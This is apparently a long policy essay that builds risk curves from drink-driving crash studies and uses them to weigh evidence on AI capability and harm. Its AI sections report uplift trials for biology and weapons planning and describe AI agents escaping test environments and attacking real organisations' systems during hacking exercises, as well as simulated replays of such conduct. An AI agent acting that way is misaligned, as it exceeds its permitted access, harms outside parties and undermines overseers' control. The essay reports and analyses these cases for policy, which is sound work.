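The relative risk is above 1 in every group but below 1 when the groups are combined. Only the increase among daily drinkers is statistically significant on its own, so Allsop concluded that the data were not enough to determine whether drivers between 0.01 and 0.05 had a different risk from sober ones. He was firmer about the practical implication, writing that even a frequent drinker "should keep his drinking and driving separate".

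The table does not show that drinking every day makes anyone a better driver. Frequent drinkers were more common in the age groups with the best accident records, and the same was true for the other main characteristics the team recorded, apart from alcohol level. Allsop thought this might explain part of their advantage.

Later researchers mostly accepted the explanation based on drinking habits. According to *Relative Risk of Fatal Crash Involvement by BAC, Age, and Gender* (Zador, Krawchuk and Voas, 2000), Hurst showed in 1973 that the dip disappears after controlling for drinking frequency. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. In *Reducing the Costs of Drinking and Driving*, Reed (1981) pointed out that people with a drinking problem probably both drive drunk more often and have more accidents when sober, which would make alcohol look more dangerous than it is. He could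 not measure either bias, and hoped that they were small or cancelled out.

Krüger and colleagues traced part of the dip to the assumption about innocent drivers. The subtraction moves ratios further from 1, so the 0.80 in the table at 0.03 to 0.039 becomes about 0.62. In the early 1990s the team equipped police cars in northern Bavaria with breath testers and asked officers to test all drivers in accidents, whether or not they suspected drinking. Police recorded who was responsible, so the team did not have to guess. The innocent drivers had a markedly different spread of alcohol levels from drivers stopped in a roadside survey. Hurst's earlier analysis had found no such difference, so the point is not settled.

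The German curve for the 1,968 drivers at fault was broadly similar to the Grand Rapids curve, and also reached a relative risk of about 25 at blood alcohol concentrations between 0.14 and 0.16. It still dipped at low concentrations, with the counts implying a relative risk of about 0.7 between 0.02 and 0.04. That estimate is based on 21 accident drivers, and the study did not separate people by drinking frequency.

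Plotted in narrow bands of blood alcohol, the German curve peaked at 0.08 to 0.10, 0.14 to 0.16 and above 0.20. Krüger and colleagues suggested that moderate drinkers, who rarely go beyond 0.10, produce the first peak, and that two groups of heavier drinkers with more tolerance produce the others. Chance may account for much of this pattern, because each band between 0.08 and 0.20 contained at most 16 roadside drivers. But the researchers were right that the drivers found at 0.15 are different people from those found at 0.05, so a risk curve does not show how one person's risk would change if they kept drinking.

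### Later studies

Blomberg's team repeated the Grand Rapids design with closer matching, going to crashes of every severity in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Grantome, a database of research grants, dates the work from June 1997 to September 1999. A week after each crash, the researchers returned to the same place at the same time and tested two passing drivers for each driver in the crash. *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*, by Compton, Blomberg and colleagues, reports 4,919 crash drivers and 10,066 controls. The researchers ran their models with and without adjustment for age, gender, marital status, ethnicity and drinking frequency.

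Crash risk rose modestly at low blood alcohol readings. AAAM's *Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit for Driving* (2009), a policy statement from an association of road-injury specialists, gives relative risks of 1.18 at 0.04, 1.38 at 0.05, 1.63 at 0.06 and 2.09 at 0.07. These figures may be too low because some drivers were not tested. In Blomberg, Peck and colleagues' *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (2005), 91.7% of the crash drivers available for testing gave a breath sample, compared with 97.9% of controls. If drivers who had been drinking were more likely to refuse, the study lost more drinkers from the crash group than from the controls.

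The study in Virginia Beach, Virginia, used almost the same design, and also matched drivers by direction of travel. It covered 20 months ending in 2012, with more than 3,000 crash drivers and 6,000 controls. Compton and Berning (2015) published a research note on the study, and Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016) gave the details in a full report. Both are titled *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*. After adjustment for age and gender, drivers at 0.05 were 2.07 times as likely to crash as drivers with no alcohol, and those at 0.08 were 3.93 times as likely. Drivers at 0.15 were 12 times as likely to crash, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

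Fatal crashes are too rare for researchers to wait for at the roadside, so Zador, Krawchuk and Voas used records from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the federal record of every fatal crash in the United States. They compared drivers in fatal crashes on weekend nights in 1995 and 1996 with 5,820 drivers stopped for a national survey on Friday and Saturday nights in autumn 1996. FARS lacked a BAC for many drivers, so statisticians had filled each gap with ten plausible values. The researchers ran every model on all ten versions of the data and widened their confidence intervals to allow for the uncertainty in those values.

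They then fitted a smooth curve. For drivers aged 21 to 34, the risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash followed this equation:

relative risk = e^(29 × BAC)

At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.065, the equation gives a relative risk of about 6.6, and at 0.13 it gives 43. Each additional 0.02 multiplies the risk by about 1.8, or by 2.4 for men aged 16 to 20.

The fit is weakest at the two ends of the curve. For men aged 16 to 20 with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or more, the model gives a relative risk of 15,560, with an interval from 939 to 257,778. The roadside survey had found only one man of that age in that range. Below 0.02, drivers aged 21 and over appeared to be less than a tenth as likely as sober drivers to die in a single-vehicle crash. If their risk had been the same, the data should have contained about 17 deaths, but there was one. Zador and colleagues thought differences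 in tolerance probably explained the dip, but had no data on drinking habits to test this. An effect this large is hard to believe, and may partly reflect how laboratories record trace amounts of alcohol.

Later work on fatal crashes found a similar pattern, using broader BAC bands. *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk* compared 1,944 drivers in fatal crashes between 2006 and 2008 with 7,719 controls. The unadjusted odds ratio was 2.65 for a BAC of 0.01 to 0.07 and 63 for 0.08 or more. *Prescription opioids, alcohol and fatal motor vehicle crashes* added data from later years and found that 56.2% of drivers in fatal crashes had been drinking, against 7.1% of controls. Its percentages imply odds ratios of about 2.6 and 75 for the same two bands. The study periods overlap, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide.

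### Why figures for the same readings disagree

AAAM's statement cites two very different risk figures for drivers with similar blood alcohol levels. One study found that risk was 38% higher at 0.05, while another found that it was 4 to 10 times higher between 0.05 and 0.07. Both can be right because the studies count different harms.

| Study | Harm counted | BAC | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
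| Allsop, Grand Rapids | Any accident | 0.05–0.079 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Blomberg and colleagues | Any crash | 0.05–0.07 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Lacey and colleagues | Any crash | 0.05–0.08 | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| Allsop, Grand Rapids | Accident with only one driver | 0.05–0.079 | 3.9 |
| Zador and colleagues | Any fatal crash | 0.05–0.079 | 3.6 to 9.9 |
| Zador and colleagues | Driver's death in a single-vehicle crash | 0.05–0.079 | 5.8 to 17.3 |

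Most of the spread in risk estimates comes from which type of harm is counted. In Grand Rapids, with the same controls, the relative risk was 1.2 for accidents with two drivers or a pedestrian and 3.9 for accidents with one driver. At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.11 and above, the relative risks were 6.9 and 65. A collision between two cars often includes a sober driver whom a drunk driver hit. Counting that person as a crash driver makes alcohol look less dangerous, a problem that doesn't arise when only one driver is involved.

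Drinking drivers also have worse crashes. In Grand Rapids, 6% of accident drivers had a BAC of 0.10 or more. In a Vermont study of 1967 to 1969, published by NHTSA, 42% of the drivers killed had a BAC that high. The places and years differ, but a gap that large mainly reflects the difference in how severe the crashes were. A study of fatal crashes therefore combines alcohol's effect on the chance of crashing with its effect on how bad the crash is.

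The ranges in the last two rows of the table reflect differences by age and sex. At a BAC of 0.05 to 0.079, the relative risk of death in a single-vehicle crash was 5.8 for drivers aged 35 and over and 17.3 for men aged 16 to 20. The interval around 17.3 is wide, from about 8 to 40, because the survey found only ten young men in that band. Whether alcohol itself affects young drivers more is less certain than these figures suggest. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), a re-analysis of the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data, called the earlier evidence mixed.

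Each of these figures also depends on the reference group. Zador and colleagues compared drinking drivers with sober drivers of the same age and sex, but sober young men were already 1.75 times as likely to die in a single-vehicle crash as sober men aged 21 to 34. Measured against those older men, the young men's relative risk rises from 17.3 to about 30. For women aged 35 and over, whose sober risk was 0.28 times that of the same men, it falls from 5.8 to 1.6. All four numbers are accurate relative risks for driving at 0.065.

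In Virginia Beach, adjusting for age and gender barely changed the alcohol results. The risk estimate moved from 2.05 to 2.07 at 0.05, and from 3.98 to 3.93 at 0.08. Drivers with the active ingredient of cannabis in their bodies had 1.25 times the odds of crashing before adjustment, but after adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol, the odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.22. The stability of the alcohol estimates is reassuring, but the adjustment did not include drinking frequency, the factor behind the Grand Rapids dip.

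Even closely matched studies disagree somewhat. At 0.05, crash risk was 38% above the sober level in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale and 107% above it in Virginia Beach. In the first two cities, risk did not reach about twice the sober level until 0.07. Differences in the cities, the years, the drivers who refused and the statistical models could all contribute. For anyone who needs a single figure at 0.05, the evidence supports roughly one and a half to two times the sober risk for crashes in general, and a higher figure only for fatal crashes.

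### How many crashes the curve explains

A researcher who knows both the curve and the share of drivers at each alcohol level can estimate how many crashes alcohol causes. In the German study, sober drivers caused 1,638 accidents and numbered 8,438 in the roadside survey, a ratio of 0.194. The survey found 10 drivers at 0.20 or above, who would have caused about 2 accidents at the sober rate. They caused 64, so about 62 were attributable to alcohol. Adding up the excess in every band gave 213 accidents, or 10.8% of the total.

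Only about 4% of that excess came from drivers under 0.08, mainly because few drivers had a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08 and their relative risk was much lower than that of very drunk drivers. Krüger and colleagues concluded that lowering the German limit from 0.08 to 0.05 could do little. Their calculation assumes that a lower limit affects only people who would otherwise have driven with a BAC between the two limits.

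The result again depends on which harm is counted. Allsop estimated that about 6% fewer drivers in Grand Rapids would have been in accidents if all of them had stayed under 0.08. Reed estimated that up to 11,700 of the 49,500 US road deaths in 1977, or 24%, would not have happened if nobody had driven after drinking, but he warned that this figure was probably too high.

### No step at the legal limit, and the risk at 0.01

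None of these curves jumps at a legal limit. Under the equation from Zador and colleagues, a driver at 0.081 is about 6% more likely to die in a single-vehicle crash than one at 0.079. But the equation can't prove that there is no step, because it assumes a smooth curve. Raw counts are a better test. In the Grand Rapids data, the estimated risk jumps from 1.95 in the band just under 0.10 to 5.9 in the band that starts there, but it falls back to 4.9 in the next band, and each of the three bands has fewer than 30 controls. There is no such jump in the German figures.

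The largest test is *Official blame for drivers with very low blood alcohol content*, in which the sociologist David Phillips and his colleagues used FARS records from 1994 to 2011, covering 570,731 people. They measured how often officials blamed only the drinking driver in collisions between a drinking driver and a sober one. That share rose almost in a straight line from a BAC of 0.01 to about 0.24, with no sudden change at 0.08. Drivers at 0.01 were 46% more likely to be solely blamed than the sober drivers they collided with, with an interval from 24% to 72%.

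The design's advantage over a roadside survey is that both drivers were in the same place, at the same moment and in the same weather, so none of those factors can confound the result. The drivers themselves may still differ, although the finding held after the researchers controlled for many of those differences. Blame is also a judgement, and an officer who smells alcohol may be quicker to blame the drinker. However, blame did not jump at 0.08, as we would expect if officers were simply applying the legal limit.

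*Buzz kills* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports on an earlier study of injury severity by Phillips and Kimberly Brewer, which used records of 1,495,667 people in fatal accidents from 1994 to 2008. They found an association between BACs well below the American limit and incapacitating injury or death. Because FARS includes only crashes in which someone died, the study can show that low levels of alcohol are associated with worse injuries, but not that they make a crash more likely.

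Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of drinking habits, because the researchers decide who drinks and how much. AAAM describes one in which Moskowitz and colleagues tested 168 drivers and concluded that most people are impaired on at least some important measures at 0.02. These tests don't measure crashes, so they cannot show how many extra accidents happen at that level, but they make it unlikely that a small drink improves driving. The crash studies leave the size of the risk below about 0.04 uncertain, and the relative risk at any single level in that range may be close to 1.

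## What evidence links AI capability to harm

An AI equivalent of the Grand Rapids study would need a record of harms, a count of comparable uses that ended without harm, and a capability score for the model involved in each case. A "use" might be one conversation, or one run of an AI agent working on a task from start to finish.

All runs of one AI model share one capability score, so on a graph of harm against capability, a million runs supply a single point on the horizontal axis. In the Grand Rapids study, each driver had their own alcohol level, so 13,000 drivers could fill fourteen bands. An equally detailed curve for AI would need good data on more than a dozen models. Because the laws count training compute, they would also need a reliable link from compute to capability, and that link is weakening.

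Nobody has assembled such data for any serious AI harm. The existing evidence comes from experiments, incident reports, records of misuse and forecasts.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI system's help with people who do not. If participants are randomly assigned to the two groups, their habits and background cannot bias the result in the way that drinking habits biased crash studies' estimates of risk at low blood alcohol levels.

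The largest public trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked on a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

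The interval is wide because only nine people finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the team would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. As with the Grand Rapids drivers at 0.06 to 0.069, there was probably some effect, but there may have been none. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

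Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

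The two results can both be right because Zhang's team counted correct answers, while Hong's team counted finished laboratory work. The crash studies also differed in what they counted. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. The difference also matters when choosing a capability measure. Before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but that result gave little idea of how novices would do in the laboratory.

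In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only a search engine, another used an AI model from the start, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure the model gave expert-level instructions in all four fields, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift, meaning one that was statistically significant and large enough to matter, only in the radiological field. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions and still add little to what a search engine offers.

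Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company used to judge the added risk of releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and was affected by one outlier, yet concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A trial too small to detect a difference cannot establish that there is none. Comparing two models also does not show how much either helps relative to having no model.

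Trial results go out of date quickly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running, according to one of its researchers (METR, 2026). *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the AI and reports that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect.

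A single uplift trial supplies one data point, for one generation of models, one type of user and one stage on the way to harm. It is more like a laboratory test of drinkers' driving skills than a study of crashes. One proposal from METR is to run trials about every six months. If researchers kept the tasks the same, the results would form a curve of success against capability. That curve would only measure success at laboratory tasks, so estimating the risk of an attack from it would still require judgement.

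### Agents that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Other developers and testers then searched their own records. Most of the cases they found came from hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. When the test machines were connected to the internet, some agents attacked real organisations.

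These incidents are the closest thing AI has to a list of crashes. They can be used to calculate an incident rate only if someone also counted the runs that ended safely.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed, which raised the total to seven runs. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, so the rate was about one in 69 million.

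Neither rate is wrong, though they differ by a factor of almost 3,000. The larger search included training sessions and tests that had nothing to do with hacking, which is like adding parked cars to the controls in the Grand Rapids study. A useful denominator for a risk curve would be the number of runs in which an agent had both a hacking task and an open route to the internet, counted separately for each model. The July report did not break down its 141,006 runs by model.

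In an invented example, model A has caused three incidents and model B has caused one. A looks three times as dangerous as B on the count alone.

| Runs of A | Runs of B | Rate for A | Rate for B | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | B, by five times |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | A, by ten times |

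The same four incidents support all three rankings. Even when the number of runs is known, four incidents are so few that chance may explain a difference in rates. If A had 30,000 runs and B had 2,000, two equally risky models would produce at least one incident for B about 23% of the time, so B's higher rate could easily be luck. If A had 3,000 runs and B had 10,000, equally risky models would give A three or more of the four incidents only about 4% of the time, which is much better evidence that A is riskier. The comparison also requires similar runs, with the same tasks, internet access and safeguards.

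The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provided a smaller but cleaner set of numbers. It ran hacking exercises 122 times in late July and found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. The ratio of 17 to 2 exaggerates the amount of evidence because one run can contain several actions. Mythos 5 must account for eight or nine of the ten runs. The 122 runs covered seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*), so ranking them would require the number of runs for each. If the institute had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned action in roughly half of its runs.

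The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known real-world harm, so the 19 are closer to swerves than to crashes. OpenAI (2026), in its account of the same tests, gives its share as two of 19 events. It also describes a separate incident at Irregular, a testing company, where a model broke into a real website. It doesn't give the number of runs for either the tests or the incident.

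A single run can mislead even people who have its full record. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. When the company later restarted that run from intermediate points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, and Anthropic concluded that it may have stopped the first time by luck.

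Researchers can measure how often a model acts harmfully in controlled replays because they know how many replays they ran. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true here, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. The rates still allow a comparison between models, which the original incidents do not.

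The count of incidents is also incomplete. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described a new process for reporting such events inside the company. OpenAI disclosed four more a month later, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that the company had rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German wiki forum until outside researchers published the evidence. The company said the event resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

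Developers that publish more about incidents will look worse in any tally of published incidents. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This does not mean Anthropic's models are seven times as dangerous. Crash researchers had a milder form of this problem when drivers refused the breath test, because they knew how many had refused.

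If runs were counted for each model, incident data could supply the lower part of a risk curve, where events are frequent and mostly minor. These data cannot show whether a model that often oversteps in tests is also more likely to cause a disaster, just as the curve for all crashes could not replace the curve for fatal ones.

### Recorded misuse

Fraud and cyberattacks by people using AI are closer to the harms that legislators worry about, but harder to connect to a capability score. Police can take a driver's blood after a crash, but a cyberattack may leave no trace on the victim's computers of the model the attacker used. The evidence may exist only in a developer's logs or, if the attacker ran an open-weight model, on the attacker's own machine.

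Public databases mostly record what journalists report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws its entries from news articles and uses AI to write the summaries. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), states both that agents breached outside companies and that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile. The entry concerns an accident during testing, so the total number of entries in the database would not be a count of misuse.

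A rising number of entries in misuse records could come from more attacks, more press interest in AI or more people using it. If recorded AI-aided attacks double in a year while AI use triples, the number of attacks per use falls by a third. Police forces and hospitals need the total number of attacks, whereas people comparing models need the rate per use for each model. Misuse records can show that a type of harm happens, and sometimes how severe it is, but they don't yet show how its frequency or severity changes with AI capability.

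### Expert and forecaster estimates

For harms that have not happened, the remaining source of evidence is people's judgement. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

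The researchers also asked about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After seeing the trial results, 65 respondents answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%.

The same respondents then considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. Their answers form a kind of curve relating novices' success to the risk of catastrophe.

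| Share completing the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.3 |

The relative risk in the last row is close to the one for drivers at 0.08 in Virginia Beach. But the Virginia Beach figure comes from counted crashes, while this one comes from the estimates of respondents who had overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold a few months before. Their estimates also can't be checked quickly. At 0.3% a year, one such outbreak would occur about every 330 years on average, so no outbreak in 2028 would be consistent with almost any of their answers.

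Still, every group expected more risk if novices did better, and the estimates moved closer together once people had seen the trial results and one another's answers. The curve shows how much weight informed people would give to a future trial. A legislator could write it down before the trial, so that the result could not change anyone's standard of proof afterwards. But the curve is a poor basis for claiming that the risk at any given level of novice performance is 0.7% and not 0.07%.

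### Where the comparison with alcohol breaks down

More data would not make the AI curve as dependable as the alcohol one, because several features that helped the crash researchers are missing.

Millions of people drive, and their crashes are largely independent of one another. But a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each releases only a few a year. Every copy of a model shares the same faults, so a weakness that appears in one run may appear in thousands on the same day. The researchers in Grand Rapids could also stop any car in the city, whereas most of the information about AI runs belongs to companies with a stake in the findings.

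Catastrophes on the scale that the New York statute defines may be so rare that their absence proves little. Suppose ten models have each been in use for a year without a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a chance as high as 26% per model per year. A hundred model-years without a catastrophe would lower that limit to about 3%, but only if the next model were like the earlier ones. Each generation is more capable than the last, so there are never data on the capability levels that matter most. Alcohol researchers had a mild version of this problem, with few data on very drunk young men.

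Safeguards change the risk a model poses without changing its capability. Anthropic judged that the filters on one of its released models, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, all of which happened with such filters off. Hong's team also used models without their safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. Safeguards also vary in quality. In the study by Zhang's team, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. AI would therefore need a separate risk curve for each level of protection, and a model, unlike a driver at 0.08, could move from one curve to another after a software update or a successful attempt to get round the filters.

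The same model could also become more dangerous a year after its release simply because people had learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping, which means the novices had not learned to get the best out of them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the AI find the fault. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that uplift depends on who the user is. Lone amateurs gain mostly information, organised groups can turn that information into action, and states may gain little in relative terms but more in absolute terms. Crash researchers also needed separate curves by age and sex, but those are easier to identify because they can be read from a driving licence.

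### Acting before the curve is complete

Setting limits now and waiting for better evidence both carry risks, though the risks of waiting are less visible. A rule based on a weak proxy can burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones, and a limit set too early may be hard to remove. But the curve linking blood alcohol to crash risk was drawn from crashes that had already happened, and filling in the top of a similar curve for catastrophic AI harms would mean living through several catastrophes. Nobody has evidence that leaving AI without limits until then is the safer choice.

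The history of drink-driving law does not support waiting for a full risk curve before setting a limit. Indiana adopted its presumption of intoxication 25 years before the Grand Rapids study produced such a curve, at a blood alcohol level that caught only very drunk drivers.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that sound policy can draw on modelling, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. A METR author argues that because safeguards take months to build, developers should have them working before a trial shows that they are needed. Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards in 2025, partly because of its own small uplift trial.

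Bommasani and colleagues also recommend evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. A good example from road safety is FARS, the federal fatal-crash record, which researchers outside government have used for decades to estimate risk curves. It works because it covers crashes in every state, however careful the state is about safety. An AI version could require developers to report, for each model, the number of agent runs, how many had internet access, which safeguards were on, and how many ended in unsanctioned action. Together with a capability score, these reports would be enough to start estimating the lower part of a risk curve.

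Europe already has some incident reporting. Under its code for developers of general-purpose models, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. The wiki episode fits none of the categories cleanly, because the agents did no measurable damage. But minor events are the ones common enough to count, so a system that records only serious harm would leave out most of the data.

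Mandatory reporting could lead developers to search less for incidents if officials or journalists ranked companies by raw counts. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search and a fourth because it kept looking, so stopping early would have given it a lower count. Requiring developers to report how many runs they searched, and by what method, would remove much of the advantage of searching less, because readers could see when a low count came from a shallow search.

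## Choosing a number on the curve

Crash risk rises smoothly with blood alcohol, so the shape of the curve doesn't determine where the limit should be. Legislatures have set limits of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15. To pick one, someone has to decide how much added danger to accept so that people can drive home after drinking.

### Weighing the trip against the harm

A simple rule is to forbid a trip when the harm that alcohol adds to it is greater than the benefit. Let p be the chance that a sober driver crashes on a trip, H the average cost of a crash and R the relative risk at the driver's alcohol level. A sober trip has an expected crash cost of p × H. A drinker's trip has an expected cost of R × p × H, so alcohol adds (R − 1) × p × H. Let B be the value of driving home after drinking, compared with the next best choice, such as taking a taxi or drinking less. The harm exceeds the benefit when

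(R − 1) × p × H > B

or, rearranged,

R > 1 + B ÷ (p × H)

The limit belongs at the alcohol level where the relative risk reaches 1 + B ÷ (p × H).

Suppose sober drivers crash on 1 in 100,000 trips and a crash costs $100,000 on average, so p × H is $1. The table uses the Grand Rapids curve for the risk of causing an accident.

| Benefit of the trip | Relative risk at the limit | BAC at the limit |
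|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | About 0.06 |
| $5 | 6 | About 0.10 |
| $24 | 25 | About 0.15 |

These dollar figures are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Because the curve is steep, people whose values for the trip differ 24-fold choose limits that differ by a factor of 2.5.

Which harms are counted matters as much as the value of the trip. Suppose the $100,000 leaves out deaths, and that sober drivers have a fatal crash on 1 in 10 million trips, each costing $10 million. That adds another $1 to the expected cost of a sober trip, but the risk of death rises much faster with alcohol than the risk of other crashes. Under the equation that Zador and colleagues fitted to drivers' deaths in single-vehicle crashes, the relative risk at 0.06 is about 5.7. At that level, alcohol adds an expected $4.70 from deaths and $1 from other crashes, which is more than a $5 trip is worth. Counting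 deaths lowers the limit for that trip from 0.10 to just under 0.06.

You can also use the rule in reverse to work out the benefit that an existing limit implies. The Virginia Beach study found a relative risk of 2.07 at 0.05 and 3.93 at 0.08. If p × H is $1, a limit of 0.05 implies that the trip is worth $1.07, and a limit of 0.08 implies $2.93. The second figure is 2.7 times the first whatever p × H is. So if English and German roads are equally dangerous, England's limit of 0.08 implies a value for a drinker's drive home that is 2.7 times the value implied by Germany's limit of 0.05.

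### What the rule leaves out

The driver gets the whole benefit of the trip, but other people bear part of the risk. A legislator who thinks that nobody should impose such a risk on others for convenience would set a lower limit than the rule gives. A legislator who thinks that drivers should be free to risk their own lives would count only the harm to others. If harm to others were half the total, p × H would fall to $0.50, and a $5 trip would be acceptable up to a relative risk of 11.

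The rule also applies to one trip at a time, so it leaves out how many people drive at each alcohol level. The number of drivers affected determines how many accidents a limit can prevent and how much police work it needs. A lower limit might be right for each trip it forbids and still prevent few accidents, as the German data suggested, especially if officers spent time on drivers at 0.06 that they would otherwise have spent on drivers at 0.16.

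A single limit has to cover people with different values of p and B. Sober young men were 1.75 times as likely as sober men aged 21 to 34 to die in a single-vehicle crash. If that ratio held for all crashes, the relative risk at the limit for a $5 trip would fall from 6 to 3.9, which supports a lower limit for young men even if alcohol affects them no more than anyone else. B is higher for a drinker in a village with no taxis than for one who lives beside a night bus route, and this is the strongest part of the rural pubs' case against a lower English limit.

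Finally, the rule assumes that drivers know their own alcohol level. In *Legislative Issues Related to Drinking and Driving*, a report for Canada's justice department, Donelson and Beirness (1985) concluded that the great majority of drinking drivers had little understanding of how their drinks translated into BAC. A limit of 0.08 will therefore deter some people who would have driven at 0.04 and fail to stop others from driving at 0.10.

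### How legislatures settled on the first limits

Nobody calculated the first limits in this way. In the late 1930s, committees of the American Medical Association and the National Safety Council, a non-profit that works on accident prevention, recommended three bands. Below 0.05, the law should presume that the driver was not under the influence. Between 0.05 and 0.15, the reading would be considered alongside other evidence, such as the officer's description of the driver. At 0.15 or above, the law should presume that the driver was under the influence. Indiana's 1939 law used this scheme, and many other states copied it.

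The committees had laboratory tests of drinkers and one small crash study. In that study, Richard Holcomb found that 47% of 270 drivers injured in crashes near Evanston, Illinois, had been drinking, compared with 12% of 1,750 drivers in ordinary traffic. Doctors already knew that many people drive worse at blood alcohol levels well below 0.15, but 0.15 was the point where people could be sure that a driver was drunk. Prosecutors had to convince jurors, many of whom drank and drove themselves, and at 0.15 hardly any expert witness would testify that a driver was fit to drive.

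At almost the same time, in 1936, Norway became the first country with a per se limit, which it set at 0.05, a third of Indiana's. The Norwegian parliament had no risk curve either, only blood tests and doctors' examinations of suspected drunk drivers. But Norway had a strong temperance movement and had banned the sale of spirits until 1927, and its lawmakers were willing to punish drivers who did not look drunk. Scientists in both countries knew much the same about alcohol, so the difference between the limits came from what voters and courts would accept.

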